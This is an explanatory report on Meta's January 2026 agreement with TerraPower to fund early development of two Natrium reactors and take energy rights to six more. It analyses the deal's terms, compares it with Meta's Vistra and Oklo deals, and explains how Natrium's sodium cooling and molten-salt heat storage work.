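# Meta's January 2026 agreement with TerraPower for Natrium reactors

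## Meta, TerraPower and how they came to a deal

On 9 January 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and TerraPower, a nuclear company that Bill Gates founded, announced an agreement to develop up to eight nuclear power plants in the United States. Meta funds early work on two of them, due as early as 2032, and holds rights to energy from up to six more, targeted for 2035. All eight would use TerraPower's Natrium design, which combines a sodium-cooled reactor with a large molten salt heat store.

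No Natrium plant is running yet, and TerraPower has never finished a power reactor. It is building the first Natrium plant, Kemmerer Unit 1, in Wyoming, but that plant is not one of the eight in Meta's agreement.

### Megawatts, heat and steady output

TerraPower (2026) said the eight units could produce up to 2.8 gigawatts (GW), or 4 GW with the help of stored heat. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and both measure power, the rate at which electricity is made or used. Energy is power multiplied by time and is usually measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A plant running at 345 MW makes 345 MWh in an hour and 8,280 MWh in a day. An ordinary commercial reactor produces about 1 GW, enough for 750,000 typical homes according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Seeks New Nuclear Reactors to Run US Data Centers* (2024). At that rate, one Natrium unit would supply about 260,000 homes.

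A reactor makes heat, and the turbine turns only part of it into electricity. Engineers measure the heat in MWt and the electricity in MWe. Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026) lists the reactor at Kemmerer Unit 1 at 840 MWt and the plant at 345 MWe. The plant is therefore 41% efficient, and the other 495 MW leaves as waste heat. Because the two ratings differ so much, comparisons between reactors need to use the same one for each.

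Each unit can supply 345 MWe around the clock, which the companies call baseload or firm power. It can also reach a peak of 500 MWe for over five hours, but it has to run below 345 MWe at other times of day to fill the heat store. The eight units can therefore supply about 2.8 GW continuously (8 × 345 MW = 2,760 MW), or 4 GW for a few hours at a time.

### TerraPower and the travelling-wave reactor

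TerraPower grew out of brainstorming sessions in Bellevue, Washington, in 2006, where Gates, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold and the physicist Lowell Wood discussed how to supply the world with low-carbon energy. According to Gilleland (2016), the company's founding chief executive, a small group started organised work early in 2007 and considered several dozen fuels and coolants that year. They settled on the travelling-wave reactor, a concept Wood was advocating. Myhrvold's invention company, Intellectual Ventures, launched TerraPower to design one, and Gates helped pay for it. The American Nuclear Society (2009) described the goal at the time as a reactor that could run for 100 years without refuelling.

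The travelling-wave reactor was attractive because, once started, it could run on depleted uranium, the leftovers of enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, so most power plants use uranium enriched to contain as much as 5%. Nearly all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which seldom splits. When it absorbs a neutron, it turns after two radioactive decays into plutonium, which splits easily. A travelling-wave reactor starts with a small zone of enriched fuel. Spare neutrons from that zone breed plutonium in the unenriched uranium beside it, which can sustain the reaction by the time the starting zone has burnt out. The burning region moves through the core in this way. Gilleland expected about 80% less waste by weight than a conventional reactor leaves for the same electricity.

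A hot region that moves is hard to cool. According to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower, GEH introduce Natrium*, TerraPower changed the design in 2011 so that the reaction stayed in the middle of the core and machinery moved the fuel instead, bringing fresh assemblies in from the edge and taking spent ones out.

The fuel itself was the harder problem. To breed plutonium and then burn it, a fuel pin has to stay in the core for decades while neutrons make its steel casing swell. According to the company's own figures in Neider (2021), *Presentation to National Academy of Sciences Engineering and Medicine*, running on unenriched fuel would mean drawing 200 megawatt-days of heat from each kilogram, compared with 60 in a modern pressurised-water reactor. TerraPower did not expect to do this until after 2050, a timetable that largely supports doubts outsiders had already raised. The Philadelphia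 Inquirer (2019) reported that many nuclear experts thought the technology did not yet work as advertised, and cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report's conclusion that such designs still needed advances in fuel and materials.

The company still planned a 600 MWe demonstration plant, followed by commercial plants of about 1,150 MWe. In 2015 it agreed with the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation to build the demonstration plant in China, and said the plant could be ready by 2022. In October 2018 the Trump administration tightened its limits on nuclear exports. GeekWire quoted Gates's year-end letter, in which he conceded that the change had made the project unlikely and hoped TerraPower might build in the United States instead. In Caixin Global's *Nuclear Power Trial in China Will ‘Not Proceed’* (2019), a TerraPower representative confirmed that the Chinese project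 was over.

### The move to Natrium

TerraPower and GE Hitachi, a supplier of reactors and nuclear services, unveiled Natrium on 27 August 2020. It drew on the travelling-wave work and on PRISM, GE Hitachi's design for a sodium-cooled reactor. In TerraPower's launch announcement, *New Technology Improves the Economics* (2020), chief executive Chris Levesque said the technology would be available in the late 2020s.

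The loss of the Chinese project probably explains the timing of the change. Levesque gave other reasons for the smaller size in *Chris Levesque Interview* (Rosenberg, 2024). Water-cooled reactors had also started small and grown later. Few places on the American grid can take a new plant of a gigawatt or more, whereas a 345 MWe unit can connect at many more sites, including retiring coal plants, and needs less cooling water. TerraPower included the heat store because utilities had been adding wind and solar power, whose output varies, and kept asking for a reactor that could follow demand. TerraPower's engineers saw that some solar plants already stored heat in molten salt at roughly the temperature of their reactor, and borrowed the idea.

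Natrium's smaller core needs richer fuel because neutrons escape more easily from a small core than from a large one. The reactor runs on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. In October 2020 TerraPower acknowledged that nobody was producing HALEU in the United States. TerraPower had set out to make enrichment nearly unnecessary, but Natrium needs more highly enriched fuel than the reactors the company hopes to improve on. Levesque still described the larger travelling-wave machine as an aspiration in 2024, but it doesn't affect what TerraPower can deliver to Meta.

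That same month the US Department of Energy chose Natrium as one of two designs for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program (ARDP), which shares the cost of a first plant. In *Funding Opportunity Highlights American Commitment to Innovation* (2020), TerraPower gave a timeline of five to seven years for an operating reactor. TerraPower officially started building the resulting plant, Kemmerer Unit 1, on 23 April 2026. Levesque had told Rosenberg to expect commercial electricity in 2031.

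TerraPower's target date for its first reactor has slipped from 2022 (the Chinese plan) to 2026 (Gilleland's paper), then to the late 2020s and then to 2031. Some of the delay came from an export decision the company could not control, and some from starting again with a different plant. Even so, this poor record makes its promise for 2032 less credible.

### Why Meta wants nuclear power

Meta's data centres run day and night, and the company is building many more of them for artificial intelligence. Until recently it met its energy goals mainly with wind and solar contracts, which totalled more than 12,000 MW worldwide by December 2024. Since 2020 it has matched all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. This matching compares totals, so surplus solar power at noon can offset consumption at midnight, when other plants supply the servers. According to Power Magazine's *Meta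 Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*, Meta expects its future data centres to be larger and to draw power more persistently, and wants plants that can run at all hours alongside its renewables.

Such plants are getting scarce where Meta needs them. Meta is building a large AI cluster called Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, inside PJM, the largest regional grid in the country. Power Magazine reported forecasts that data centres in PJM will add up to 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030, while power stations totalling almost 40 GW may retire by 2030. The price PJM pays generators to be available was nearly ten times the previous year's in the auction for 2025/26.

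The new plants are a bet on how much electricity Meta will need in the 2030s, since a reactor that arrives in 2032 cannot supply a data centre when it opens in 2027. Meta says it plans for its energy years before a data centre opens. It is also a different kind of customer from the one TerraPower had in mind. Levesque (2021), in *Hearing on Nuclear Energy*, told a Senate committee that Natrium was for grids with a lot of wind and solar power, where its ability to ramp up and down would be useful. A data centre's demand is much flatter, and Meta mainly needs the 345 MWe from each unit. The heat store may be more useful to the surrounding grid than to Meta.

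### The request for proposals

On 3 December 2024 Meta announced that it would ask nuclear developers for bids. Data Center Dynamics noted that a rare species of bee, found on the land for a planned AI data centre, had reportedly obstructed Meta's first attempt at a nuclear supply deal. Microsoft had by then agreed to take all the power from a revived reactor at Three Mile Island. Camacho (2024), in *Meta joins Big Tech push for nuclear-powered data centers*, pointed out that Meta differed from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in openly requesting bids.

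In *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024), Meta asked for 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States, with delivery from the early 2030s. It wanted developers who could build several units, because it thought building repeatedly offered the best chance of lowering costs quickly. The developers would also have to obtain permits, find finance, and build and run the plants. Meta would consider small modular reactors or larger ones, as World Nuclear News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks up to 4 GW nuclear capacity* reported, and set 7 February 2025 as the deadline for initial proposals. According to ESG Dive, a Meta spokesperson said the projects would support the company's data centres in general, not particular sites.

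Meta also explained why it was committing so early. When it began buying renewable energy more than a decade earlier, that industry was already growing, and Meta could work out contracts that suited both sides. Nuclear plants cost more to build, take longer to develop, face more regulation and run for longer. A buyer who waits until a plant is nearly ready may find that nobody has started one. This is a sound reason to commit early, but doing so puts the buyer's money at risk at the stage when a project is most likely to fail. Building the same design repeatedly can lower costs, but TerraPower has yet to complete its first plant.

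By June 2025 Meta had received more than 50 qualified submissions, covering sites in over 20 states, and had drawn up a shortlist. It gave priority to sites where work could go ahead quickly and with a high degree of certainty. It had also slightly changed its description of the goal. The previous December it aimed to add 1 to 4 GW of capacity, but it now described the request as "targeted at catalyzing early development activity" for that amount. Even successful early development may produce no electricity, and the later wording is closer to what Meta signed with TerraPower.

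### The Constellation contract and the January announcements

Meta gave that progress report while announcing a different sort of deal, with Constellation Energy, which owns the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. The 20-year contract starts in 2027 and covers 1,121 MW, and Constellation will add 30 MW to the plant's capacity.

The Clinton deal is a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms. Clinton produces 1,121 MWh every hour at full output. The buyer usually pays an agreed price for each megawatt-hour, whatever the market price, and pays nothing for hours when the plant is idle. This gives the owner a reliable income, which helps keep Clinton, an existing plant, open.

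A contract of this kind brings in no revenue for years when the reactor exists only as a design, though it may help the developer borrow. In the meantime, somebody has to pay for the engineering and the licence applications. Meta agreed to provide funding to TerraPower at that stage.

Meta had hoped to finish its selection in 2025 and announced the results on January 9, 2026. Besides the TerraPower agreement, it announced deals with Vistra for power from existing nuclear plants and with Oklo for a new reactor campus in Ohio. Meta said the three deals would total up to 6.6 GW by 2035. TerraPower's eight units and Oklo's planned 1.2 GW would together provide 4 GW, the top of the range in the request for proposals. The two Natrium units whose early development Meta is funding account for 690 MW of that and had no site when the agreement was announced.

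## What the agreement commits each side to

Meta and TerraPower did not publish the contract when they announced it, so outsiders have to work from the two statements the companies issued on 9 January 2026. Both mix three kinds of promise: money for early work, a claim on future energy, and target dates.

### Funding for two units, rights to six

The safer reading of TerraPower's announcement is that Meta will fund "early development activities" for two Natrium units and get rights to energy from up to six more. Meta also described its commitment as funding the development of two units. TerraPower used broader language elsewhere in the announcement, with "8 Natrium Advanced Nuclear Plants" in the headline and "up to 8" in the first sentence, and wrote that Meta's money would support deployment of the plants.

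Neither company listed the early development activities. For a power plant, these usually mean finding and surveying a site, fitting the design to it, applying for a grid connection and preparing licence applications. They end well before construction, which accounts for most of the spending. Bloomberg (2026) reported three days after the announcement that BloombergNEF, its energy research group, estimated TerraPower and Oklo would have to invest more than $14 billion in new reactors to supply Meta. The estimate included only two of the eight TerraPower units, totalling 690 MW. Neither company's statement commits Meta to paying for construction, even of the first two units.

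Neither company said outright that Meta will buy the power from the first two units. TerraPower wrote that the eight plants would provide Meta with up to 2.8 GW, so Meta presumably expects to take their power too. But the only entitlement the companies describe is to energy from the six further units.

Meta and TerraPower have not said which kind of "rights for energy" they agreed, and the phrase could mean several things. With a purchase option, Meta could require TerraPower to sell it the power on terms already agreed. With a right of first refusal, TerraPower could negotiate with another customer, but Meta could match the offer and take the power itself. A right of first offer is weaker, since TerraPower would only have to approach Meta before anyone else. All three are common enough in this business that Oklo's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, includes them in a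 warning that its existing and future agreements may limit its dealings with new customers.

In every version, Meta has a right to a unit's energy but no obligation to buy it, and TerraPower may have to hold back energy it could sell elsewhere. That right is worth nothing if nobody builds the unit, and neither company said that TerraPower must build one.

Meta's wording in the same post supports this reading. It wrote "we will purchase" about Vistra's plants and gave a quantity and a 20-year period, but described the TerraPower deal in terms of funding, rights and "eight potential units". Meta was announcing its largest nuclear deal and had good reason to mention a firm order if it had placed one. The contract may still bind the two sides more tightly than their statements suggest, but the public evidence doesn't support describing the deal as a purchase of eight plants.

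### The capacity figures and the dates

All the headline figures come from two numbers, a unit's steady output of 345 MWe and its peak output of 500 MWe.

| Units | Calculation | Total | Figure the companies gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two units, steady output | 2 × 345 MWe | 690 MWe | 690 MW |
| First two units, peak output | 2 × 500 MWe | 1,000 MWe | 1 GW |
| Six further units, steady output | 6 × 345 MWe | 2,070 MWe | 2.1 GW |
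| All eight units, steady output | 8 × 345 MWe | 2,760 MWe | 2.8 GW |
| All eight units, peak output | 8 × 500 MWe | 4,000 MWe | 4 GW |

Meta also mentioned "an additional 1.2 GW of built-in storage". This is the 1,240 MWe difference between the last two rows, and it is available for only a few hours at a time.

Meta's 6.6 GW figure for its three January deals is based on steady output. Vistra's 2,609 MW, Oklo's 1,200 MW and TerraPower's 2,760 MW add up to 6,569 MW. TerraPower accounts for 42% of that total. The two units whose development Meta is funding make up about a tenth of the total, and the six further units make up almost a third.

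Three phrases in the statements qualify their numbers and dates. "Up to eight" sets a maximum but no minimum, so building two plants, or none, would be consistent with it. "As early as 2032" gives the earliest date the companies think possible, so a first unit in 2036 would not contradict it. Meta described the six further units as "targeted for delivery by 2035", which is an aim. TerraPower's January statement gave no date for those six. After interviewing Andrew Richards, TerraPower's vice president of government affairs, GeekWire reported that all eight should be operating by 2035 if they are built.

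By August, TerraPower (2026) was giving 2035 as the date for the whole deal of "up to eight" American plants. It no longer distinguished the two units with funding from the six with only rights attached. Anyone who first read about the deal in this form would probably think it firmer than it is.

"Delivery" is vague too, since it might mean the end of construction or the in-service date, when a plant starts commercial operation. These are about a year apart at Kemmerer Unit 1. TerraPower expects to complete the plant in 2030, while Power Magazine reported that it would load fuel around 2030 and seek commercial operation in 2031. Because Meta wants electricity, the in-service date is the sensible one to hold the companies to.

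### What the companies have not disclosed

The sum Meta is paying is not public. Both companies called the deal Meta's largest support for advanced nuclear technology. That is true by capacity, since Oklo's project is less than half the size, but outsiders cannot check whether it is true in dollars. It is also unclear whether Meta pays all at once or in stages as TerraPower completes parts of the work. Payment in stages would let Meta stop at little cost.

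The price of the power, if the two sides have agreed on one, is also not given. A unit running at 345 MWe for a year would produce about 3 million MWh, so each $10 added to the price per megawatt-hour would cost Meta about $30 million a year per unit, or $240 million for all eight. If the price is still open, the rights to the six further units may give Meta little more than priority over other buyers.

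The companies have not published any conditions on when Meta can exercise those rights. Meta might have to do so by a fixed date, only after Kemmerer Unit 1 has run successfully, or unit by unit as TerraPower finds sites. The companies have not published exit terms either, so it is unclear whether Meta can withdraw after the early work and whether it would get any money back.

The January statements also do not specify who would own the two units. TerraPower could own them and sell power to Meta, a utility could own them, or investors could hold them through a separate company with Meta among the shareholders. In its 2024 request for proposals, Meta asked for developers that would finance, build and run the plants themselves, which suggests that it did not want to own them.

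Delay may be the largest expense, because somebody has to pay interest on borrowed money while an unfinished plant earns nothing, and buy replacement power. Eric Chung, a partner at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Power Magazine that Meta seemed to be absorbing the risk of cost and schedule overruns in the TerraPower and Oklo deals, but stressed that he had not seen the terms.

In August TerraPower chose the Korean builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction as the EPC (engineering, procurement and construction) contractor for up to eight future Natrium units, which might shift some of that risk to Hyundai. Hyundai is to guarantee completion, price and performance. If the final contracts keep those guarantees, Hyundai would pay for at least part of any delay. The number matches Meta's eight, which suggests they may be the same units, but TerraPower did not say they were, and it said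 the fleet could include plants abroad.

Meta's accounts reveal little about its commitments to TerraPower. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter results, Meta reported $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contractual commitments. It attributed most of them to cloud computing capacity, servers, network equipment, data centres and consumer hardware. The passage on commitments does not mention TerraPower or nuclear power. By July the total had risen to $349.31 billion, mostly for cloud capacity, according to BTW Media.

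The lack of disclosure doesn't show that the commitment is small or missing. A development payment of $100 million would be 0.04% of the first-quarter total, so Meta would have no reason to list it separately. Meta also reported agreements of three to 25 years to buy clean and renewable energy with no fixed or minimum volume, so its spending depends on how much it buys. If Meta signed a contract of that type for Natrium power, the cost might never appear among its fixed commitments. TerraPower was privately owned when it made the deal and did not have to publish its side of the agreement.

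As the agreement is publicly described, both companies could honour it without any reactor producing electricity. Meta would pay for the early work, TerraPower would do it, and the rights to the six further units could lapse. The clearest sign that Meta had taken on a larger obligation would be a power purchase agreement for the first two units, with a price and a start date. For the six further units, it would be an announcement that Meta had exercised its rights to a particular plant.

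### How the Vistra and Oklo contracts differ

Meta's other two deals of 9 January show what firmer terms look like.

| | Vistra | Oklo | TerraPower |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta pays for | Power from running plants, and from upgrades to them | Future power, in advance | Early development of two units |
| Full capacity | 2,609 MW by 2034 | Up to 1,200 MW by 2034 | Up to 2,760 MW, targeted for 2035 |
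| First power | Late 2026 | As early as 2030 | As early as 2032 |
| Location when announced | Three existing plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | Pike County, Ohio | None |

The Vistra contracts are ordinary power purchase agreements. Meta buys 2,176 MW for 20 years from two operating plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse. Another 433 MW will come from uprates, modifications that let a reactor produce more power, at those two plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. According to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, the purchases were to start in late 2026. The uprates still need regulatory approval, so a sixth of the Vistra capacity is uncertain, whereas all of TerraPower's capacity depends on plants that nobody has started to build.

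Oklo's deal is closer to TerraPower's, since Oklo has no commercial reactor running either. Meta pays Oklo for some of the electricity before the plant exists. A buyer that prepays like this normally gets the money back as credit on later bills, and how much it loses if the plant never runs depends on the contract. Orrick's *Oklo, Meta Announce Agreement in Support of 1.2 GW Nuclear Energy Development* (2026), an announcement from the law firm that advised Oklo, presents the transaction as the first of its kind.

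Oklo has also disclosed much more than TerraPower. Meta and Oklo signed the prepayment agreement on 5 January 2026, and Oklo will spend Meta's money on nuclear fuel for the first phase. On an earnings call in March, Oklo said that this phase would be 150 MW and was targeted for around 2030, and that it owned about 206 acres at the site.

Even so, Oklo told investors in its annual report that it had no binding power purchase agreement with any customer to run a plant or deliver electricity. AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's third-quarter 2026 earnings call, lists the prepayment and a reservation of capacity as binding parts of the Meta deal, but says there is no binding commitment to build the reactor.

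Four days after the announcement, *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026), in the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear News, described TerraPower's terms as "less developed" than Oklo's and noted that the locations of all eight reactors were undecided. Oklo's later disclosures support this assessment of the contract, but TerraPower was further ahead with the regulator. The NRC's staff had finished their safety evaluation for Kemmerer Unit 1 in December 2025, while the NRC had denied Oklo's only licence application in 2022.

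### Whether such an announcement is worth much

A sceptic would say that a technology company can attach its name to gigawatts of nuclear power by paying for some engineering studies, that the developer gains a famous customer, and that neither side has to explain itself if the later plants are never built. Oklo's annual report shows how much larger an announced deal can be than the obligation behind it. The report describes Oklo's 12 GW agreement with Switch, a data centre company, as one of the largest corporate power purchase agreements in history, but also states that Oklo has no binding power purchase agreement with anyone.

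Meta argued that its deals give Oklo and TerraPower "greater business certainty" and allow them to raise capital. This is plausible even if the obligations are modest. Money for early work lets TerraPower begin on two more units before it has a buyer for their power, and a customer with Meta's income makes a later purchase contract more credible. TerraPower did not credit Meta with bringing in Hyundai, and it said Hyundai's guarantees were meant to help it borrow on conventional commercial terms, so it was still trying to persuade lenders seven months after the Meta deal.

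Meta's claim is stronger for the first two units than for the other six. The work it is funding on the first two can produce a site, a licence application and a cost estimate that an investor can examine. For the other six, Meta holds rights it may never use, which give a lender very little to rely on until Meta turns them into a contract to buy.

Chung worried about who would pay if the risk grew too large for the companies. He told Power Magazine that very large overruns might lead them to seek help from state legislatures, and cited New Hampshire and Connecticut, where state laws require electricity customers to subsidise the Seabrook and Millstone nuclear plants. Meta says it pays the full cost of the energy its data centres use, so that other consumers don't have to. Chung wanted an open discussion of how to protect customers, and thought Meta and its partners might have to publish some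 of their terms to make that possible.

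## How a Natrium plant makes and stores energy

A Natrium reactor runs at full power all day, while the plant's electrical output can rise and fall. The reactor heats liquid sodium, the sodium heats molten salt, and the salt boils water to drive a steam turbine. Two large salt tanks sit between the reactor and the turbine. Operators can change the output by filling the hot tank at some hours and emptying it at others.

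### Fast neutrons and liquid sodium

When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and two or three fast neutrons, which can split more atoms. Most power reactors use water both to cool the core and to slow these neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. The hydrogen nuclei in water weigh about as much as a neutron, so a neutron loses half its energy in an average collision with one. Natrium uses sodium as its coolant instead. A sodium nucleus is 23 times heavier than a neutron, so a neutron loses only about 8% of its energy when it hits one. The neutrons therefore stay fast, which is why engineers call Natrium a fast reactor.

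Fast neutrons suited the travelling-wave reactor because a fast core has more neutrons to spare for breeding plutonium. Natrium depends much less on breeding, and using fast neutrons means it needs more highly enriched fuel. For an electricity buyer, sodium's main benefit is that it can get very hot without high pressure.

Water has to be under high pressure to stay liquid at the temperatures a power plant needs. The TerraPower study *Application of Natrium sodium fast reactor plants to supply heat and power* (Berz, Petroski and colleagues, 2025) gives about 345°C and 155 bar for a typical pressurised-water reactor. (One bar is roughly atmospheric pressure.) Sodium stays liquid up to 880°C at atmospheric pressure, so the reactor vessel can have thinner walls, and leaking coolant would not suddenly turn to steam.

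Sodium has serious drawbacks too. It burns in air and reacts violently with water, so leaks and fires are an important licensing question. It freezes at 98°C, so operators have to heat the pipes when the reactor is cold. It is also opaque, so operators have to move fuel without seeing it.

The higher temperature makes salt storage practical. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a pressurised-water reactor can supply heat at only 270–280°C, and the cold tank has to stay 40–100°C above the salt's melting point to keep the salt from freezing. The nitrate mixture common in solar plants melts at around 220°C, so a pressurised-water reactor could warm it by about 20°C at most and would need an enormous amount of it to store much heat. Salts with lower melting points widen this range, but it remains narrow.

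Solar engineers worked with a much wider temperature range. In Martin Marietta Aerospace's *Molten Salt Thermal Energy Storage Subsystem Research Experiment*, an American project from around 1980, the cold tank held salt at 288°C and the hot tank at 566°C. Natrium's sodium is not quite hot enough to heat salt to 566°C.

### From the core to the turbine

The core of Kemmerer Unit 1 will contain 162 fuel assemblies, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each assembly is a bundle of thin steel tubes that hold slugs of uranium alloyed with 10% zirconium. Sodium fills the gap between each slug and its tube and helps heat escape. Most reactors use uranium oxide, a ceramic that conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter at its centre.

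The core sits near the bottom of a deep pool of sodium. Pumps drive the sodium up through the core, where its temperature rises from 360°C to 510°C in the preliminary design. Carrying away 840 MW of heat at that temperature rise takes about 4.4 tonnes of sodium every second. TerraPower's *Regulatory Management of Natrium Nuclear Island and Energy Island Design Interfaces* (2022), a report to the NRC, describes a vessel with no pipes or fittings below the surface of the pool, so a broken pipe cannot drain it. A second steel vessel, the guard vessel, fits closely around the first and would catch a leak.

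Neutrons make the sodium in the pool radioactive, so it stays inside the reactor building. It flows through two heat exchangers in the vessel, where it warms a separate supply of clean sodium. Two loops of pipe carry the clean sodium to a neighbouring building, where it heats the salt. The clean sodium is at a slightly higher pressure than the pool, so a leak in a tube between them would push clean sodium into the pool, keeping the radioactive sodium in.

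In that building, the clean sodium passes through four sodium-to-salt heat exchangers, two on each loop. Pumps move salt from the cold tank through the exchangers to the hot tank. The salt is at higher pressure than the sodium, so a leak in an exchanger would force salt into the sodium loop. Salt and sodium react chemically, which is one reason the exchangers need more testing than most of the plant.

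The rest resembles a solar thermal plant. Pumps move hot salt through a series of heat exchangers that preheat water, boil it and superheat the steam, and the cooled salt returns to the cold tank. Berz and colleagues put the most efficient steam conditions at about 131 bar and 497°C. A salt loop and a sodium loop separate the high-pressure water from the reactor. The steam drives a commercially available type of turbine, and a cooling tower removes the waste heat.

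The steam temperature is only 13°C below the preliminary design's sodium temperature of 510°C, a small difference for driving heat through three exchangers in a row. Berz and colleagues assumed sodium at 540°C and an improved fuel that TerraPower expects to license in the early 2030s, so the first plants will probably use cooler steam.

Natrium is 41% efficient, compared with about 31% for a typical water-cooled reactor, mainly because its steam is hotter. The maximum theoretical efficiency of any heat engine depends on its highest and lowest temperatures. With waste heat leaving at 30°C, the limit is about 61% for steam at 497°C and 45% for steam at 280°C. Real turbines fall well short of both limits, but hotter steam still makes them more efficient.

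A Natrium unit's actual output may be lower than its 345 MWe rating. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), from the independent experts who advise the NRC, lists 336 MWe for Kemmerer Unit 1, at 40% efficiency. Weather makes a bigger difference, because warm, humid air cools the plant less well. Berz and colleagues modelled three reactors on the Gulf Coast in summer heat and got 961 MWe, or 320 MWe each. Eight units in those conditions would supply about 2,560 MWe, 200 MWe less than the figure in Meta's agreement.

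### Cooling the reactor after shutdown

A reactor still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. In a Natrium reactor, this decay heat would start at around 50 MW, about 6% of full power, and fall below 10 MW within several hours. Decay heat melted three reactor cores at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

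Natrium's main defence against overheating is a set of air ducts around the guard vessel. Hot sodium rises in the pool and carries heat to the reactor vessel wall, which radiates it across a narrow gap to the guard vessel. Outside air flows past the guard vessel, warms up and rises out through a stack, drawing in more air. TerraPower designed the system without fans, dampers or switches, so it runs all the time without operator action. As a result, the plant constantly loses a little useful heat.

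A second system takes heat from the clean sodium loops and releases it to the air. During ordinary shutdowns, blowers push air through the system. If the power fails, dampers fall open and natural draught moves the air instead.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the construction permit but wanted more evidence for this design before the plant operates. TerraPower still has to validate its models of how sodium and air circulate without pumps, and show that the long air passages would stay open after an external event.

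The best experimental support comes from EBR-II, a small sodium reactor in Idaho with metal fuel. In April 1986, its operators disabled the automatic shutdown and then cut power to the main pumps at full output. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away with no damage to the fuel. The operators then repeated the test, this time cutting off the reactor's normal heat removal, with a similar result. Natrium relies on the same physics, but EBR-II produced only 62.5 MWt, less than a thirteenth of Natrium's heat. A larger core responds differently in detail, so the tests are good evidence for the principle but weaker evidence for Natrium's safety margins.

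### One day of output

The reactor's heat limits each unit to 8,280 MWh of electricity a day, the equivalent of a steady 345 MWe.

Suppose the operators run the plant at its full 500 MWe for 5.5 hours in the evening. That uses 2,750 MWh and leaves 5,530 MWh for the other 18.5 hours, an average of 299 MWe.

| Part of the day | Output | Electricity made | Change in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 hours of filling | 299 MWe | 5,530 MWh | +853 MWh |
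| 5.5 hours of peak output | 500 MWe | 2,750 MWh | −853 MWh |
| Whole day | 345 MWe on average | 8,280 MWh | 0 |

The last column shows how much electricity the stored heat can produce. While the hot tank fills, the turbine uses about 728 MWt of the reactor's 840 MWt, and the other 112 MWt goes into the tank. By evening the tank has gained about 2,080 MWh of heat, enough to add 155 MWe for 5.5 hours. If the salt cools by 200°C as it releases this heat, the plant needs roughly 25,000 tonnes of salt.

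Storage therefore shifts about 850 MWh from one part of the day to another without adding any energy. The real figures would be slightly worse than those in the table because the tanks lose some heat, the pumps use electricity, and a turbine built for 500 MWe is less efficient at 299 MWe.

The operators could also fill the tank quickly. Power Magazine reports that PacifiCorp, the utility expected to take power from Kemmerer Unit 1, assumed in its planning that a Natrium plant could vary its output between roughly 100 and 500 MWe. At 100 MWe, the tank would be full after about three and a half hours. This would suit a grid with too much solar power at midday, but if the surplus lasted longer, operators would have to raise the plant's output or reduce the reactor's power.

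The eight units' stores would hold about 6.8 GWh between them, roughly a tenth of what the eight reactors make in a day. Describing storage only in gigawatts, as in "gigawatt-scale storage", confuses power with energy. Power Magazine and Meta both gave the eight units' storage as 1.2 GW, without including how long the stores could deliver that power.

The eight plants could produce the 4 GW cited in the January announcement for 5.5 hours before dropping below 2.8 GW to refill the tanks. Multiplying 4 GW by 24 hours would therefore overstate their daily output by 45%.

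When TerraPower first described the energy store to the regulator in a 2022 report, it put the capacity at about four hours at 500 MWe. It now promises more than five hours. A licence application for Meta's units would show how much storage they will have.

### What the store is worth to a data centre

A data centre that draws a constant 345 MW can use the reactor's steady output directly, without using the heat store. Berz and colleagues at TerraPower reached the same conclusion for a similar customer, a Gulf Coast chemical complex that normally generates 700 MWe and whose needs change little over a typical day. They modelled three Natrium reactors supplying its steam and electricity, and found no need for significant heat storage. Their design kept only enough salt to fill the pipes and smooth out brief fluctuations. TerraPower had little reason to understate the store's usefulness, because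 it promotes the store as one of Natrium's main attractions.

Berz and colleagues also wrote that customers could choose the peak output and the size of the energy store. Meta might therefore save money by ordering smaller tanks and a smaller turbine. The plants would then still provide 2.8 GW, but their peak output would be below 4 GW.

The store offers some protection against short failures. If the reactor stopped with the hot tank full, the turbine could continue at 345 MWe for about two and a half hours. If the turbine stopped with the hot tank empty, the reactor could run for about as long before filling it.

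Refuelling takes far longer than the store can cover. The Gulf Coast study assumed that each reactor would stop for refuelling every 24 months and that one of the three would be refuelling 17.3% of the time, or about 42 days per reactor every two years. At that rate, Meta's first two units would be out of service for about 42 days each, leaving the pair able to supply only 345 MWe for about 84 days in every two years. Meta would still need the grid or another power plant to keep its servers running.

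Producing more power in the evening could earn more than running at constant output if prices vary enough during the day. If Meta continues to use 345 MW around the clock, the plant is 46 MW short during the 18.5 hours when it is filling its heat store, and Meta buys the difference from the grid. In the evening, the plant has 155 MW to sell. Before losses, the daily gain is 850 MWh times the difference between the evening price and the price at other times. A difference of $30 per MWh would bring in about $25,500 a day, or $9.3 million a year if it happened every day. Evening prices can exceed midday prices by more than that on a grid with a lot of solar power, but where prices barely change during the day, the trade would earn almost nothing.

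Payments for being available may be worth more. Power Magazine reported that in PJM, the grid that includes Meta's Ohio data centre, the auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28 both reached a price cap of just over $329 per megawatt per day. At that price, an extra 155 MW would earn at most about $18.6 million a year, because PJM gives only partial credit to storage that runs out after a few hours. Only a plant that served PJM would receive these payments.

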